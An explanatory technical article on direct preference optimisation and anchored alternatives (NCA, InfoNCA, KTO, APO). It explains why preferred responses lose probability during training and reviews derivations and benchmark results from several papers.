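# Anchored preference losses (NCA, KTO and APO) and the falling likelihood of preferred responses

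## How a preferred response can lose probability under DPO

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a method for fitting a language model to human preferences. Each training example contains a prompt, two answers and a label showing which answer is better. DPO widens the gap in probability between the better answer and the worse one, but it doesn't constrain either probability on its own. In practice, the better answer often becomes less probable during training. Noise-contrastive alignment (NCA), Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) and anchored preference optimisation (APO) instead compare each answer with a level called an anchor, which adds some form of constraint on the individual probabilities.

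A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$ ($w$ for winner, $l$ for loser). People or a strong language model judge which response is better. A language model gives every possible response a probability, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (words or word pieces). For any long text that product is tiny, so researchers use its natural logarithm, measured in nats. A log probability of −250 is not unusual for a paragraph of dialogue.

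Before preference training, developers usually fine-tune the model on example answers (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT) and freeze a copy of the result as the reference model, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The log-ratio of a response is its log probability under the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, minus its log probability under the reference model. The log-ratio is zero if the response is as probable as it was before preference training, and negative if its probability has fallen.

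### The DPO loss and the level it leaves out

The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has two stages. Developers first fit a reward model, a network that gives each response a score $R(x,y)$, to the comparisons. They then train the language model to earn high scores, with a penalty for moving away from the reference model. The penalty is a positive constant $\beta$ times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. DPO, which appeared in May 2023, uses neither a reward model nor reinforcement learning. *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of Lambert's book on RLHF, derives DPO and lists Zephyr, Llama 3 Instruct and Tülu 3 among the models whose developers used it or a variant of it.

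The derivation starts from the fact that the RLHF problem has an exact solution. The best model reweights the reference model by the exponential of the score:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(R(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

Here $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Nobody can compute it, since it is a sum over all possible responses. Solving for the score gives

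$$R(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

The Bradley-Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons, sets the probability that $y_w$ beats $y_l$ at $\sigma(R_w-R_l)$, where $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$ is the sigmoid function. Both scores contain the same term $\beta\log Z(x)$, so it cancels in the difference. What remains is the implicit reward, $\beta$ times the log-ratio, written $r_w$ for the chosen response and $r_l$ for the rejected one. The loss, the quantity that training reduces, is

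$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\log\sigma(r_w-r_l).$$

The cancellation makes DPO cheap, and it also throws away the level. Add any constant $c$ to both implicit rewards and the loss stays exactly where it was, because $(r_w+c)-(r_l+c)=r_w-r_l$. Only the reward margin, $r_w-r_l$, counts. With $\beta=0.1$, two quite different outcomes of training look like this:

| | Log-ratio, chosen | Log-ratio, rejected | $r_w$ | $r_l$ | Margin | Loss |
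|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Outcome A | +20 | −10 | +2 | −1 | 3 | 0.049 |
| Outcome B | −20 | −50 | −2 | −5 | 3 | 0.049 |

In outcome B the chosen response is about 485 million times less probable than before, yet the loss has improved by as much as in outcome A. Over a response of 200 tokens, this is a modest average drop of 0.1 nats per token, which lowers the probability of each token by roughly ten per cent. Still, the chosen response should have become more probable, and the loss does not penalise the drop. A log probability cannot rise above zero, but it has no lower limit, so it can keep falling while other responses gain the probability that the pair loses.

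Outcome B is close to what happens in practice. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tracks GPT-2 Medium, a small and old model, over 1,000 epochs (passes through the data) on 100 pairs from HH-RLHF, a public set of comparisons between assistant replies. Between the first epoch and the last, the average log probability of the chosen responses fell from −247.2 to −308.3, and that of the rejected responses fell from −258.9 to −436.9. Because the rejected responses fell further, the gap grew from 11.7 to 128.6 nats. Training for 1,000 epochs on 100 pairs is extreme, but the average for the chosen responses had already dropped to −280.5 after 100 epochs.

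*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) shows that the DPO loss also follows from a weaker RLHF objective, whose penalty covers only the responses in the dataset, typically two per prompt. Suppose that some response outside the dataset has a reward at least as high as those inside it, which is likely given how many responses there are. Then the best model under the weaker objective gives every response in the dataset, including the chosen one, at most $1/e$, about 37%, of its reference probability. The theorem concerns the optimum rather than the path of training, so it does not predict a fall in any given run. But because the DPO loss follows from this objective as well as the intended one, it cannot be relied on to keep the chosen response's probability from falling.

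It helps to split the loss into two forces. Call $a=-\partial L/\partial r_w$ the upward weight, the strength with which the loss pushes $r_w$ up at a given moment, and $b=\partial L/\partial r_l$ the downward weight, the strength with which it pushes $r_l$ down. For DPO,

$$a=b=\sigma(r_l-r_w).$$

Both weights are 0.5 at the start, 0.047 once the margin reaches 3, and 0.953 for a pair that the model has backwards by 3. They are equal for every pair at every step, since a loss that depends only on a difference cannot treat its two sides differently. The same equality is visible in the gradient, the direction in which training moves the model's parameters, where one coefficient multiplies both responses:

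$$\nabla_\theta L_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\beta\,\sigma(r_l-r_w)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

The constant $\beta$ determines how far the model moves before the weights approach zero. A margin of 3 requires a difference of 30 nats between the log-ratios at $\beta=0.1$, and 300 nats at $\beta=0.01$.

$r_w$ can fall even though the upward weight is always positive, because the same parameters produce both responses and pushing down the probability of $y_l$ can also lower that of $y_w$. With equal weights, nothing in the loss corrects for this. The upward weight also doesn't increase when $r_w$ drops below zero. In outcome B it is 0.047, the same as in outcome A.

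### Likelihood displacement

Several groups noticed in 2024 that chosen and rejected responses tended to lose probability together. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named the phenomenon likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. It occurs when training lowers both the preference loss and the average log probability of the chosen responses over the dataset. The same definition applies to a single pair.

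The probability that leaves the chosen response has to go somewhere, and the harm depends on where. Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if the responses that gain are as good as the chosen one, for instance because they mean the same thing. They call it catastrophic if the gainers are substantially worse. (Sometimes a fall is even desirable, as when the chosen response is itself poor.)

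In the first experiment by Razin and colleagues, each prompt contains a statement, and the model has to reply in a single token whether it would say such a thing. They fine-tuned three models on suitable answers for one epoch, then ran DPO for 100 steps on one randomly picked prompt with a fixed pair of tokens. They repeated this for ten prompts. The table gives the probability of the chosen token at the start and at its lowest point, averaged over the ten runs. "Variants" are tokens for the same word with different capitalization or a leading space.

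| Model | Chosen over rejected | Chosen probability | Gainers with the same meaning | Gainers with another meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | variants of Yes | none listed |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | variants of No | Yes and its variants |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.77 | variants of Yes | none listed |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | variants of No | yes, Yeah |
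| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | variants of Yes | none listed |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | variants of Sure | Maybe, No, Never |

The loss of probability does little harm when the preferred and rejected tokens are opposites, because the model shifts towards another spelling of the right answer. But when the tokens are near-synonyms, it shifts towards the opposite answer. For example, training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" made it more likely to reply "Yes".

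The experiment also showed that several previously proposed causes of displacement are not necessary. Other researchers had blamed limited model capacity, interference among many training samples or tokens, or the preceding round of SFT. But the chosen token lost probability even when an eight-billion-parameter model was trained on a single sample with one-token responses. Displacement also occurred in base models without SFT, and under IPO, a pairwise loss that replaces the sigmoid with a squared error.

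Razin and colleagues attribute the drop to the geometry of the model's internal vectors. A language model turns the text so far into a hidden vector and scores each candidate next token by the inner product of that hidden vector with the token's own vector. Training on a pair moves the hidden vector along the difference between the two token vectors, chosen minus rejected. If the two tokens are similar, most of what their vectors share cancels out, and the difference can point well away from the chosen token's vector. Any other token whose vector lines up with the difference gains. Razin and colleagues prove that if the hidden vector stays fixed, the chosen token in this one-prompt setting can never lose probability.

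For longer responses the analysis yields a similarity measure, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let $H_w$ be the sum of the hidden vectors that the model produces along the chosen response and $H_l$ the sum along the rejected one. Then

$$\mathrm{CHES}=\langle H_w,H_l\rangle-\lVert H_w\rVert^2,$$

and a higher score predicts a deeper fall. To test it, Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs of UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, by their score, cut out subsets of 512 pairs at five points of the ranking, and ran DPO on each. The order of the subsets by score matched the order by displacement perfectly. On the lowest-scoring subset the chosen responses gained probability, so plain DPO does not always push them down. Edit distance, the count of changes that turn one text into the other, did not predict displacement, although earlier work had proposed it. So "similar"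 here means similar inside the model, and a reader comparing the two texts may not spot it. Length muddies the measure somewhat, because pairs with a high score often have a rejected response longer than the chosen one.

Razin and colleagues used DPO to try to make two chat models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, refuse more unsafe requests. Both already refused many. Each model wrote two responses to every unsafe prompt in SORRY-Bench, a test set for refusals. A judge model labelled the responses, refusals were preferred to non-refusals, and a reward model broke ties. After training, the refusal rate on the training prompts had fallen from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The drops on held-out prompts were similar. The training aimed only to increase refusals, so a trade of safety for helpfulness cannot explain the result.

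The likely explanation is the same as in the No over Never example. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, and lowering the probability of one also lowered the probability of the other. Razin and colleagues' checks support this. When they kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-corrected CHES scores, the refusal rate rose instead of falling. Training on more varied responses from a range of models, labeled by human raters, raised the probability of the chosen responses and did not reduce refusals either. Adding an SFT term to the loss also prevented the drop, though it raised the refusal rate less than filtering did. They do not claim that such failures are universal, and they note that DPO has improved many general-purpose models, where displacement may mostly be benign. They left open whether KTO has the same problem.

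Later papers have found the same fall in other settings. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, compared Llama 3-8B before and after DPO and found that the average chosen log probability also falls on test data. To show how similar the responses in an UltraFeedback pair can be, they cite one pair in which both are the single word "Female." *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) plots a run in which the chosen response's log probability rises slowly at first and then falls, while the rejected response's falls throughout. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports that both log probabilities fall in Pythia-410M, another small model, after the switch from SFT to DPO.

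Pipano and colleagues ran the most detailed follow-up, tracking individual chosen responses while they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for four epochs on TL;DR, a set of Reddit posts with pairs of summaries. Of the chosen responses that lost probability in the first epoch, 99.63% lost more in each of the next three. This fits a loss whose upward weight does not respond to the level of $r_w$. As of September 2026, *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) still lists displacement as a critical issue for this family of methods. The evidence relies heavily on small models, and Pipano and colleagues, like Yang and colleagues, were promoting a replacement for DPO.

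### Reward accuracy, ranking accuracy and win rate

Researchers use three measures of the result of preference training, and displacement affects them differently. Reward accuracy is the share of held-out pairs in which $r_w$ exceeds $r_l$. It is the natural measure for DPO because it counts positive margins, and shifting both rewards by the same amount changes neither it nor the loss. Ranking accuracy is the share of held-out pairs in which the model gives the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one, without comparison to the reference model.

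Reward accuracy and ranking accuracy can disagree on a single pair. Suppose the reference model gives the chosen response a log probability of −60 and the rejected one −40, and training lowers these to −62 and −50. The chosen response has lost probability, but the rejected one has lost more. The log-ratios are −2 and −10, so with $\beta=0.1$ the margin is $-0.2-(-1.0)=0.8$. Because the margin is positive, the pair counts as correct for reward accuracy. It counts as wrong for ranking accuracy because the trained model still assigns the rejected response $e^{12}$ (about 160,000) times the probability of the chosen one.

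That failure is separate from displacement, though the example contains both. Razin and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Angelica Chen and others for the finding that DPO can fail to correct a model's ranking. In Razin and colleagues' own experiments, the chosen response often stayed more probable than the rejected one even as the probability of both fell. Ranking accuracy is also biased against long chosen responses, because each additional token lowers a response's log probability.

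Win rate is the share of prompts on which a judge, usually a strong language model, prefers the trained model's answer to a baseline's. Unlike the other two measures, it evaluates text that the model writes. Pipano and colleagues had GPT-4 compare summaries from their DPO model with summaries from the model they started from, on 512 held-out examples. The DPO model won 51.8% of the comparisons after one epoch, 45.0% after two and 34.7% after four. With their own variant of DPO, under which the chosen responses lost less probability, the win rate stayed between 50.6% and 51.0%. The link between lost probability and lower win rate is suggestive at best, because the chosen responses had already lost probability after the first epoch, when DPO had its best win rate, and four passes over one dataset can harm a model in other ways.

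### The idea of an anchor

One remedy keeps DPO and adds an explicit likelihood term or a penalty. NCA, KTO and APO, which are the subject from here on, instead change the scoring by comparing a response's implicit reward with an anchor. The anchor may be zero, which corresponds to the response's probability under the reference model, or it may be an estimate of the KL divergence, a target value or a running average. With an anchor at zero, the chosen response is above the anchor in outcome A and below it in outcome B, so a loss that scores each response separately can distinguish the two outcomes. The upward weight on the chosen response and the downward weight on the rejected one no longer have to be equal, and the upward weight can grow as the chosen response becomes less likely. This doesn't guarantee that the chosen response becomes more likely, because the gradient from the rejected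 response still acts on the same parameters.

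## Noise-contrastive alignment: classifying each response against the reference model

Noise-contrastive alignment (NCA) puts the anchor at zero, the level at which a response is exactly as probable as it was before preference training. *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024) derives the loss from noise-contrastive estimation, an older technique that fits a probability model by training a classifier to tell real data from artificial noise. In NCA, the reference model supplies the noise. The real data would be responses from an ideal model that nobody has, so the derivation has to work without them.

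### Guessing where a response came from

The ideal model, $\pi^*=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{R/\alpha}/Z$, is the exact solution of the RLHF problem that DPO also starts from. Chen and colleagues write $\alpha$ for the reward temperature, which is $\beta$ in the DPO derivation. A lower $\alpha$ concentrates the ideal model more on the highest-scoring responses. They use $\beta$ only to scale log-ratios into implicit rewards. We set $\beta=1$ for now, so the implicit reward $r$ is the log-ratio.

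Now toss a fair coin. On heads, draw a response from the ideal model, and on tails, draw one from the reference model. By Bayes' rule, someone who sees only the response should put the probability of heads at

$$P(\text{ideal}\mid x,y)=\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi^*(y\mid x)+\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}=\frac{e^{R(x,y)/\alpha}}{e^{R(x,y)/\alpha}+Z(x)}.$$

A response that is twice as probable under the ideal model as under the reference model came from the ideal model with probability 2/3. For a response that is equally probable under both, this probability is 1/2.

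NCA needs no separate network for the guessing. The language model in training takes the place of the ideal model in the formula, and the guess becomes

$$\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_\theta+\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}=\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\right)=\sigma(r).$$

The zero anchor enters here, since $r=0$ is the point of indifference between the two sources. Training the classifier in the usual way, by maximum likelihood, means minimising

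$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}\big[\log\sigma(r)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[\log\sigma(-r)\big].$$

If the model gets every guess right, it has become the ideal model.

The first average runs over responses that nobody can draw. Importance sampling gets around this. It replaces the average with one over responses from the reference model, in which each response carries the weight $\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}=e^{R/\alpha}/Z$. The constant $Z(x)$ is the average of $e^{R/\alpha}$ under the reference model, so the mean over $K$ scored responses to the same prompt gives an estimate of it. The result is the $K$-response loss:

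$$L_{\mathrm{NCA}}=-\sum_{i=1}^{K}\Big[s_i\log\sigma(r_i)+\tfrac{1}{K}\log\sigma(-r_i)\Big],\qquad s_i=\frac{e^{R_i/\alpha}}{\sum_{j}e^{R_j/\alpha}}$$

The $K$ shares $s_i$ add up to one, so their average is $\tfrac1K$. At the start of training, when every $r_i$ is zero, the net push on response $i$ is $\tfrac12(s_i-\tfrac1K)$. The loss therefore raises the likelihood of responses whose share is above the average and lowers the likelihood of those below it.

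A preference pair has no scores, only a winner. Letting $\alpha$ go to zero covers this case, because the whole share then goes to the better response. With $K=2$, $s_w=1$ and $s_l=0$, the loss is

$$L_{\mathrm{NCA}}=-\log\sigma(r_w)-\tfrac12\log\sigma(-r_w)-\tfrac12\log\sigma(-r_l).$$

TRL, Hugging Face's open-source training library, offers this pairwise form as a setting of its DPO trainer.

### InfoNCA, the version that contains DPO

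Chen and colleagues derived a sister method, InfoNCA, from a slightly different guessing game. Here the classifier sees $K$ responses at once, one from the ideal model and the others from the reference model, and has to pick out the ideal one. The correct probability for response $i$ turns out to be the same share $s_i$, and the loss compares it with the model's own shares:

$$L_{\mathrm{InfoNCA}}=-\sum_{i=1}^{K}s_i\log\frac{e^{r_i}}{\sum_j e^{r_j}}$$

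With two responses, only the chosen response's term remains in the InfoNCA loss as the reward temperature goes to zero. That term is $-\log\big[e^{r_w}/(e^{r_w}+e^{r_l})\big]$, which equals $-\log\sigma(r_w-r_l)$, the DPO loss. So DPO is a limiting case of InfoNCA, and the derivation doesn't use the Bradley-Terry model.

The losses differ because the classification tasks behind them differ. Picking one response from a set only requires comparing the candidates with each other, so a constant added to every implicit reward cancels. Classifying a single response means comparing it only with the reference model, so the constant doesn't cancel and affects the loss.

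### The weights and the target of ln 2

Differentiating the pairwise NCA loss gives the upward weight on the chosen response and the downward weight on the rejected one:

$$a=1-\tfrac32\,\sigma(r_w),\qquad b=\tfrac12\,\sigma(r_l)$$

Each weight depends on only one response. The table gives the weights for the two outcomes that DPO could not distinguish and for a point near the optimum of NCA.

| | $r_w$ | $r_l$ | DPO, $a=b$ | NCA, $a$ | NCA, $b$ | NCA loss |
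|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 1.386 |
| Outcome A | 2 | −1 | 0.047 | −0.321 | 0.134 | 1.347 |
| Outcome B | −2 | −5 | 0.047 | 0.821 | 0.003 | 2.194 |
| Near the optimum | 0.69 | −5 | 0.003 | 0.000 | 0.003 | 0.958 |

Before training, both NCA weights are 0.25, half of DPO's. The first gradient step therefore points in the same direction under either loss, and if DPO's first step lowers the chosen response's likelihood, NCA's does too. The gradients differ after that. In outcome B, the chosen response's log-probability has fallen by 20 nats (at $\beta=0.1$). This outcome lowers the DPO loss but raises the NCA loss above its value before training. NCA's upward weight on the chosen response is then about 245 times its downward weight on the rejected one. Even with this strong correction, updates to the shared parameters can still lower the chosen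 response's likelihood.

DPO has no equivalent of the negative weight in outcome A. The upward weight reaches zero when $\sigma(r_w)=2/3$, or $r_w=\ln 2\approx0.69$, and beyond that point the loss lowers the chosen response's likelihood. At $\beta=0.1$ the target is a log-ratio of 6.9 nats, or 1,024 times the reference probability. At $\beta=0.01$ it is 69 nats, a factor of about $10^{30}$. A short answer with a log probability of −40 under the reference model cannot rise that far, because it reaches certainty after gaining 40 nats, while the upward weight is still positive.

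The rejected response has no such target. Its downward weight shrinks as $r_l$ falls but never reaches zero, so making the response less probable always lowers the loss slightly. At $r_l = -5$ the weight is only 0.003, but the response's log-probability is already 50 nats below its value under the reference model if $\beta=0.1$, and 500 nats below if $\beta=0.01$.

Unlike preference pairs, scored data give the weaker responses a floor, a finite implicit reward below which the loss stops pushing them. If the implicit rewards could move independently, the $K$-response loss would be lowest at $r_i=\ln(Ks_i)$ for every response. For example, four responses with scores 9, 7, 7 and 5 and a reward temperature of 2 have shares $s_i$ of 0.53, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.07, so their targets are 0.76, −0.24, −0.24 and −1.24. The middling responses lose only a little probability. As the temperature goes to zero,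 the floor disappears and the target for the best response becomes $\ln K$, which is the $\ln 2$ of the pairwise loss when $K=2$.

The term $-\log\sigma(r_w)$ pushes the chosen response's likelihood up, and the two half-weighted terms push the likelihoods of both responses down. Roitman (2026) blurs this in his textbook, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*. He describes the chosen response's falling likelihood under DPO as likelihood collapse, then writes that the half-weighted terms penalise high reward for both responses "(preventing collapse)", which could easily be read to mean that these penalties prevent the fall. At $r_w=-2$, $-\log\sigma(r_w)$ contributes 0.88 to the upward weight and the penalty on the chosen response subtracts 0.06. Without $-\log\sigma(r_w)$, the loss would lower both rewards indefinitely. If the loss instead lacked the penalty on the chosen response, the upward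 weight would be $1-\sigma(r_w)$, which is always positive, so the loss would keep raising the chosen response's reward without limit.

Vu, Zhao and Wang (2026) correctly explain in *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech* that $-\log\sigma(r_w)$ supports the chosen response, while the penalty on that response keeps its score from growing without limit.

### How far the guarantee reaches

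Chen and colleagues credit NCA with a guarantee that InfoNCA lacks, namely that at the optimum the best response has an implicit reward of at least zero. Their theorem gives the optimal reward under NCA as

$$r^*(x,y)=\frac{R(x,y)}{\alpha}-\log\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{R(x,y')/\alpha}\big].$$

The subtracted term is the logarithm of an average, and an average cannot exceed the largest value in it. So $r^*$ cannot be negative for the highest-scoring response. Under InfoNCA the optimal reward is $R/\alpha+C(x)$, where $C(x)$ can be any number, so the reward for that response can be positive or negative.

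The proof assumes unlimited model capacity and data. With unlimited capacity, the model can set each response's probability independently, except that the probabilities must sum to one. Likelihood displacement comes from the interference between responses that this assumption removes.

The theorem also assumes that the responses are sampled from the reference model, and "best" here means the best of everything that model could write, whereas a chosen response is only the better of two. Suppose the reward temperature is 1, the chosen response scores 4, the rejected one scores 2, and the reference model mostly writes answers that score 6. The average in the formula is then about $e^6$, and the optimal reward for the chosen response is about −2, so in theory its probability should fall. The pairwise loss still pushes that reward toward $+\ln 2$, because it estimates the average from only the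 two responses in the pair, both of which score below the model's usual answers. In practice, therefore, this rough estimate keeps up the probability of a mediocre chosen response, which the theorem does not guarantee.

The code also departs from the derivation when $\beta$ differs from 1. The derivation defines the model as $\pi_\theta=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{r}$. For the probabilities to sum to one, $e^r$ must average exactly 1 under the reference model, a property Chen and colleagues call self-normalisation. But the code sets $r$ to $\beta$ times the log-ratio, as DPO does, so $e^{r/\beta}$ averages 1 instead. For any $\beta$ below 1, the average of $e^r$ is then below 1 unless the model is identical to the reference, so the model cannot reach the theorem's optimum.

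The gap can be large under the pairwise loss. Suppose both responses in every pair are sampled from the reference model and a consistent judge ranks them without ties. A response that beats a fraction $p$ of the reference model's output then has the target $\ln 2p$. With $\beta=1$, hitting every target multiplies each response's reference probability by $2p$, and the probabilities still sum to one because $p$ averages one half. With $\beta=0.1$, the factor is $(2p)^{10}$, which averages $2^{10}/11$, or about 93. The probabilities would then have to sum to about 93, so no model can hit every target, whatever its capacity.

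In the ideal setting, this guarantee doesn't distinguish NCA from InfoNCA, because another theorem in the same paper shows that with unlimited capacity InfoNCA has the same optimal policy, $\pi^*$. The constant $C(x)$ in the formula for the reward is fixed, because a language model's probabilities must sum to one. The best response is therefore at least as probable under $\pi^*$ as under the reference model, whichever loss is used. The methods differ on finite data, where NCA's weights depend on the level of $r_w$ and DPO's don't.

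### Measured likelihoods

Chen and colleagues plotted the likelihood of the preferred responses during training. It fell under DPO and rose under NCA, both with preference pairs and with scored responses. They report this result only as curves.

Vu and colleagues ran an independent test and reported measurements, although their models produce speech. Their main model, CosyVoice, has 300 million parameters and generates speech tokens the way a language model generates text. The chosen responses were recordings of human readers, converted into the model's tokens, and the rejected responses were the model's own attempts at the same sentences. After two epochs, they measured the average change per token in the log probability of fixed sequences. They also measured the word error rate, the percentage of words that a speech recogniser gets wrong in the generated speech. It was 3.87% before preference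 training.

| Loss | $\beta$ | Change, human recordings | Recordings that gained | Change, model's own speech | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.1 | −0.348 | 0% | −1.448 | 4.59% |
| DPO | 0.01 | −3.473 | 0% | −22.301 | 29.78% |
| NCA | 0.1 | +0.033 | 96.0% | −0.420 | 3.76% |
| NCA | 0.01 | +0.061 | 97.6% | −7.078 | 3.67% |

Consistent with the weights, both losses lowered the probability of the model's own speech, but only NCA raised that of the recordings. The gains were small, and they were less uniform on a second speech model, GPT-SoVITS. There, NCA raised the log-probability of the recordings by 0.018 nats per token on average, and 74.7% of them gained. When Vu and colleagues took the chosen responses from a stronger speech synthesiser, the share that gained on GPT-SoVITS was 65.5%, so the average can rise while about a third of the chosen responses become less likely.

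Roitman recommends a small $\beta$, such as 0.01, to give the absolute likelihood term more weight. But $\beta$ scales the log-ratios in all three terms alike, so a smaller value lets both responses move further before the weights respond. In the experiment shown in the table, cutting $\beta$ to 0.01 raised the target for the chosen response tenfold, but the measured gain less than doubled. The fall in the likelihood of the model's own speech, the rejected response, grew about seventeenfold. The smaller $\beta$ mostly strengthened the push against rejected responses in this experiment, without harming the word error rate.

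Higher likelihood also did not reliably go with better speech. When the chosen responses for CosyVoice came from the stronger synthesiser, DPO lowered their log probability by 0.318 nats per token and reduced the word error rate to 3.27%. NCA raised their log probability by 0.038 nats per token, but its word error rate was higher, at 3.62%. Vu and colleagues report single measurements and caution against relying on small differences, but the example shows that measuring the likelihood of the chosen responses cannot replace testing the output.

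### Reasoning benchmarks

The original evidence for NCA comes largely from mathematics and code. Chen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and the larger Mixtral-8×7B on 220,000 pairs from UltraInteract, a preference dataset for reasoning tasks, mixed with 340,000 pairs from UltraFeedback. They trained with both losses for one epoch at $\beta=0.1$. Only Mixtral first had supervised fine-tuning on UltraInteract's preferred responses. The scores are percentages, and SFT marks the model before preference training.

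| Benchmark | 7B SFT | 7B DPO | 7B NCA | 8×7B SFT | 8×7B DPO | 8×7B NCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBH (general reasoning) | 60.9 | 61.7 | 60.8 | 75.6 | 74.9 | 75.6 |
| LeetCode (code) | 3.3 | 2.2 | 3.3 | 16.7 | 17.2 | 21.1 |
| HumanEval (code) | 28.1 | 31.7 | 26.8 | 61.0 | 47.6 | 62.8 |
| GSM-Plus (maths) | 28.5 | 12.1 | 32.3 | 57.6 | 55.8 | 61.5 |
| MATH (maths) | 5.8 | 6.4 | 11.7 | 40.1 | 35.3 | 41.6 |
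| TheoremQA (maths) | 7.0 | 9.8 | 11.0 | 25.9 | 26.9 | 26.9 |
| SVAMP (maths) | 26.9 | 34.1 | 65.3 | 85.9 | 67.3 | 86.8 |
| ASDiv (maths) | 35.8 | 46.1 | 74.3 | 87.5 | 75.7 | 86.9 |
| Average | 24.5 | 25.5 | 35.7 | 56.3 | 50.1 | 57.9 |

On the 7B model, NCA leads DPO by ten points, but nearly all of that lead comes from three sets of school-level word problems, GSM-Plus, SVAMP and ASDiv. Over the other five benchmarks, NCA averages 22.7 and DPO 22.4. On HumanEval, which tests the writing of short programs, DPO improved the model and NCA made it slightly worse.

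With the larger model, however, DPO lowered six of the eight scores, including drops of 13 points on HumanEval and 19 on SVAMP. NCA gained 1.6 points on average over the model it started from. Its main benefit here was avoiding the losses that DPO caused. This fits the likelihood explanation, because the larger model had just learned to imitate the responses that DPO then made less probable.

Chen and colleagues propose that explanation as a hypothesis. In reasoning data the preferred response is often the correct solution, so a loss that makes it less probable works against the earlier fine-tuning. The experiment doesn't isolate the cause, since replacing DPO with NCA at the same $\beta$ also changes how strong the updates are and how far they move the model. Chen and colleagues also didn't tune $\beta$ for either loss on these tasks, so later comparisons that tune both equally are a better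 guide to how the two rank.

### Instruction following and the choice between the losses

For general instruction following, Chen and colleagues trained the same 7B model on UltraFeedback alone, which has about 64,000 prompts, each with four responses written by various language models and scored from 0 to 10 by GPT-4. NCA and InfoNCA used all four responses and their scores, while standard DPO paired the best response with a random one of the other three. One DPO variant paired the best response with each of the others, and another used all six possible pairs. GPT-4 judged the trained models' answers on MT-Bench, which scores them out of ten, and AlpacaEval, which reports a win rate against a fixed baseline. People also compared some answers with those of the standard DPO model.

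| Method | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval | Human win rate against DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 6.45 | 85.20% | not measured |
| KTO | 7.12 | 91.93% | not measured |
| IPO | 7.45 | 90.62% | not measured |
| DPO | 7.34 | 90.60% | 50.0% |
| DPO, best against each other response | 7.22 | 91.60% | 58.1% |
| DPO, all six pairs | 7.38 | 90.29% | 48.1% |
| InfoNCA | 7.63 | 92.35% | 56.9% |
| NCA | 7.52 | 90.31% | 59.4% |

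DPO and NCA score similarly on both automatic benchmarks, and the human comparison favours NCA. But NCA was trained on twice as many responses. Chen and colleagues also varied the number of responses per prompt, which allows a fairer comparison. With two responses, InfoNCA is almost the same as DPO. It scored 7.38 on MT-Bench and 90.7% on AlpacaEval, while NCA scored 7.32 and 89.9%. With four responses, NCA's scores rose to 7.52 and 90.3%. So NCA's small lead over DPO on MT-Bench seems to come from the extra responses, and these results show no sign that a rising chosen likelihood helped.

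The scores may have contributed little. The default reward temperature was 0.01, so if the scores enter the loss on their original scale, a lead of half a point gives the best response $e^{50}$ times the weight of the runner-up. The $K$-response loss then effectively treats each prompt's responses as one winner and three losers.

Chen and colleagues also tested the anchor by removing the reference model from the implicit reward, leaving $\beta$ times the plain log probability. NCA's MT-Bench score dropped from 7.52 to 5.82, below that of the starting SFT model, and its KL divergence from the SFT model rose from 0.39 to 3.32. InfoNCA's score fell further, from 7.63 to 4.65. The weights suggest why. A plain log probability is never above zero, so the reward can't reach the positive target for the best response (close to $\ln 4$ with four responses and a low reward temperature). Zero also becomes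 a poor anchor, because a reward of zero now means that the response has probability 1 rather than the same probability as under the reference model.

Chen and colleagues also searched over a grid of values for $\alpha$ and $\beta$. DPO collapsed at some settings, particularly when the model had moved far from its starting point, while NCA stayed stable over a wider range. The speech experiments support this, since the cut in $\beta$ that ruined DPO's output left NCA's intact.

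"Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards" recommends NCA for mathematics and coding, where good responses are rare and it helps to stay close to the ones in the dataset. It also recommends considering NCA whenever DPO training is unstable. It suggests DPO for tasks such as summarisation and role-play, where the data show only which of two answers someone preferred and neither is an ideal answer. The recommendation for mathematics has the best support. The coding recommendation relies on results from the larger model, and the DPO recommendation relies on differences of less than a point.

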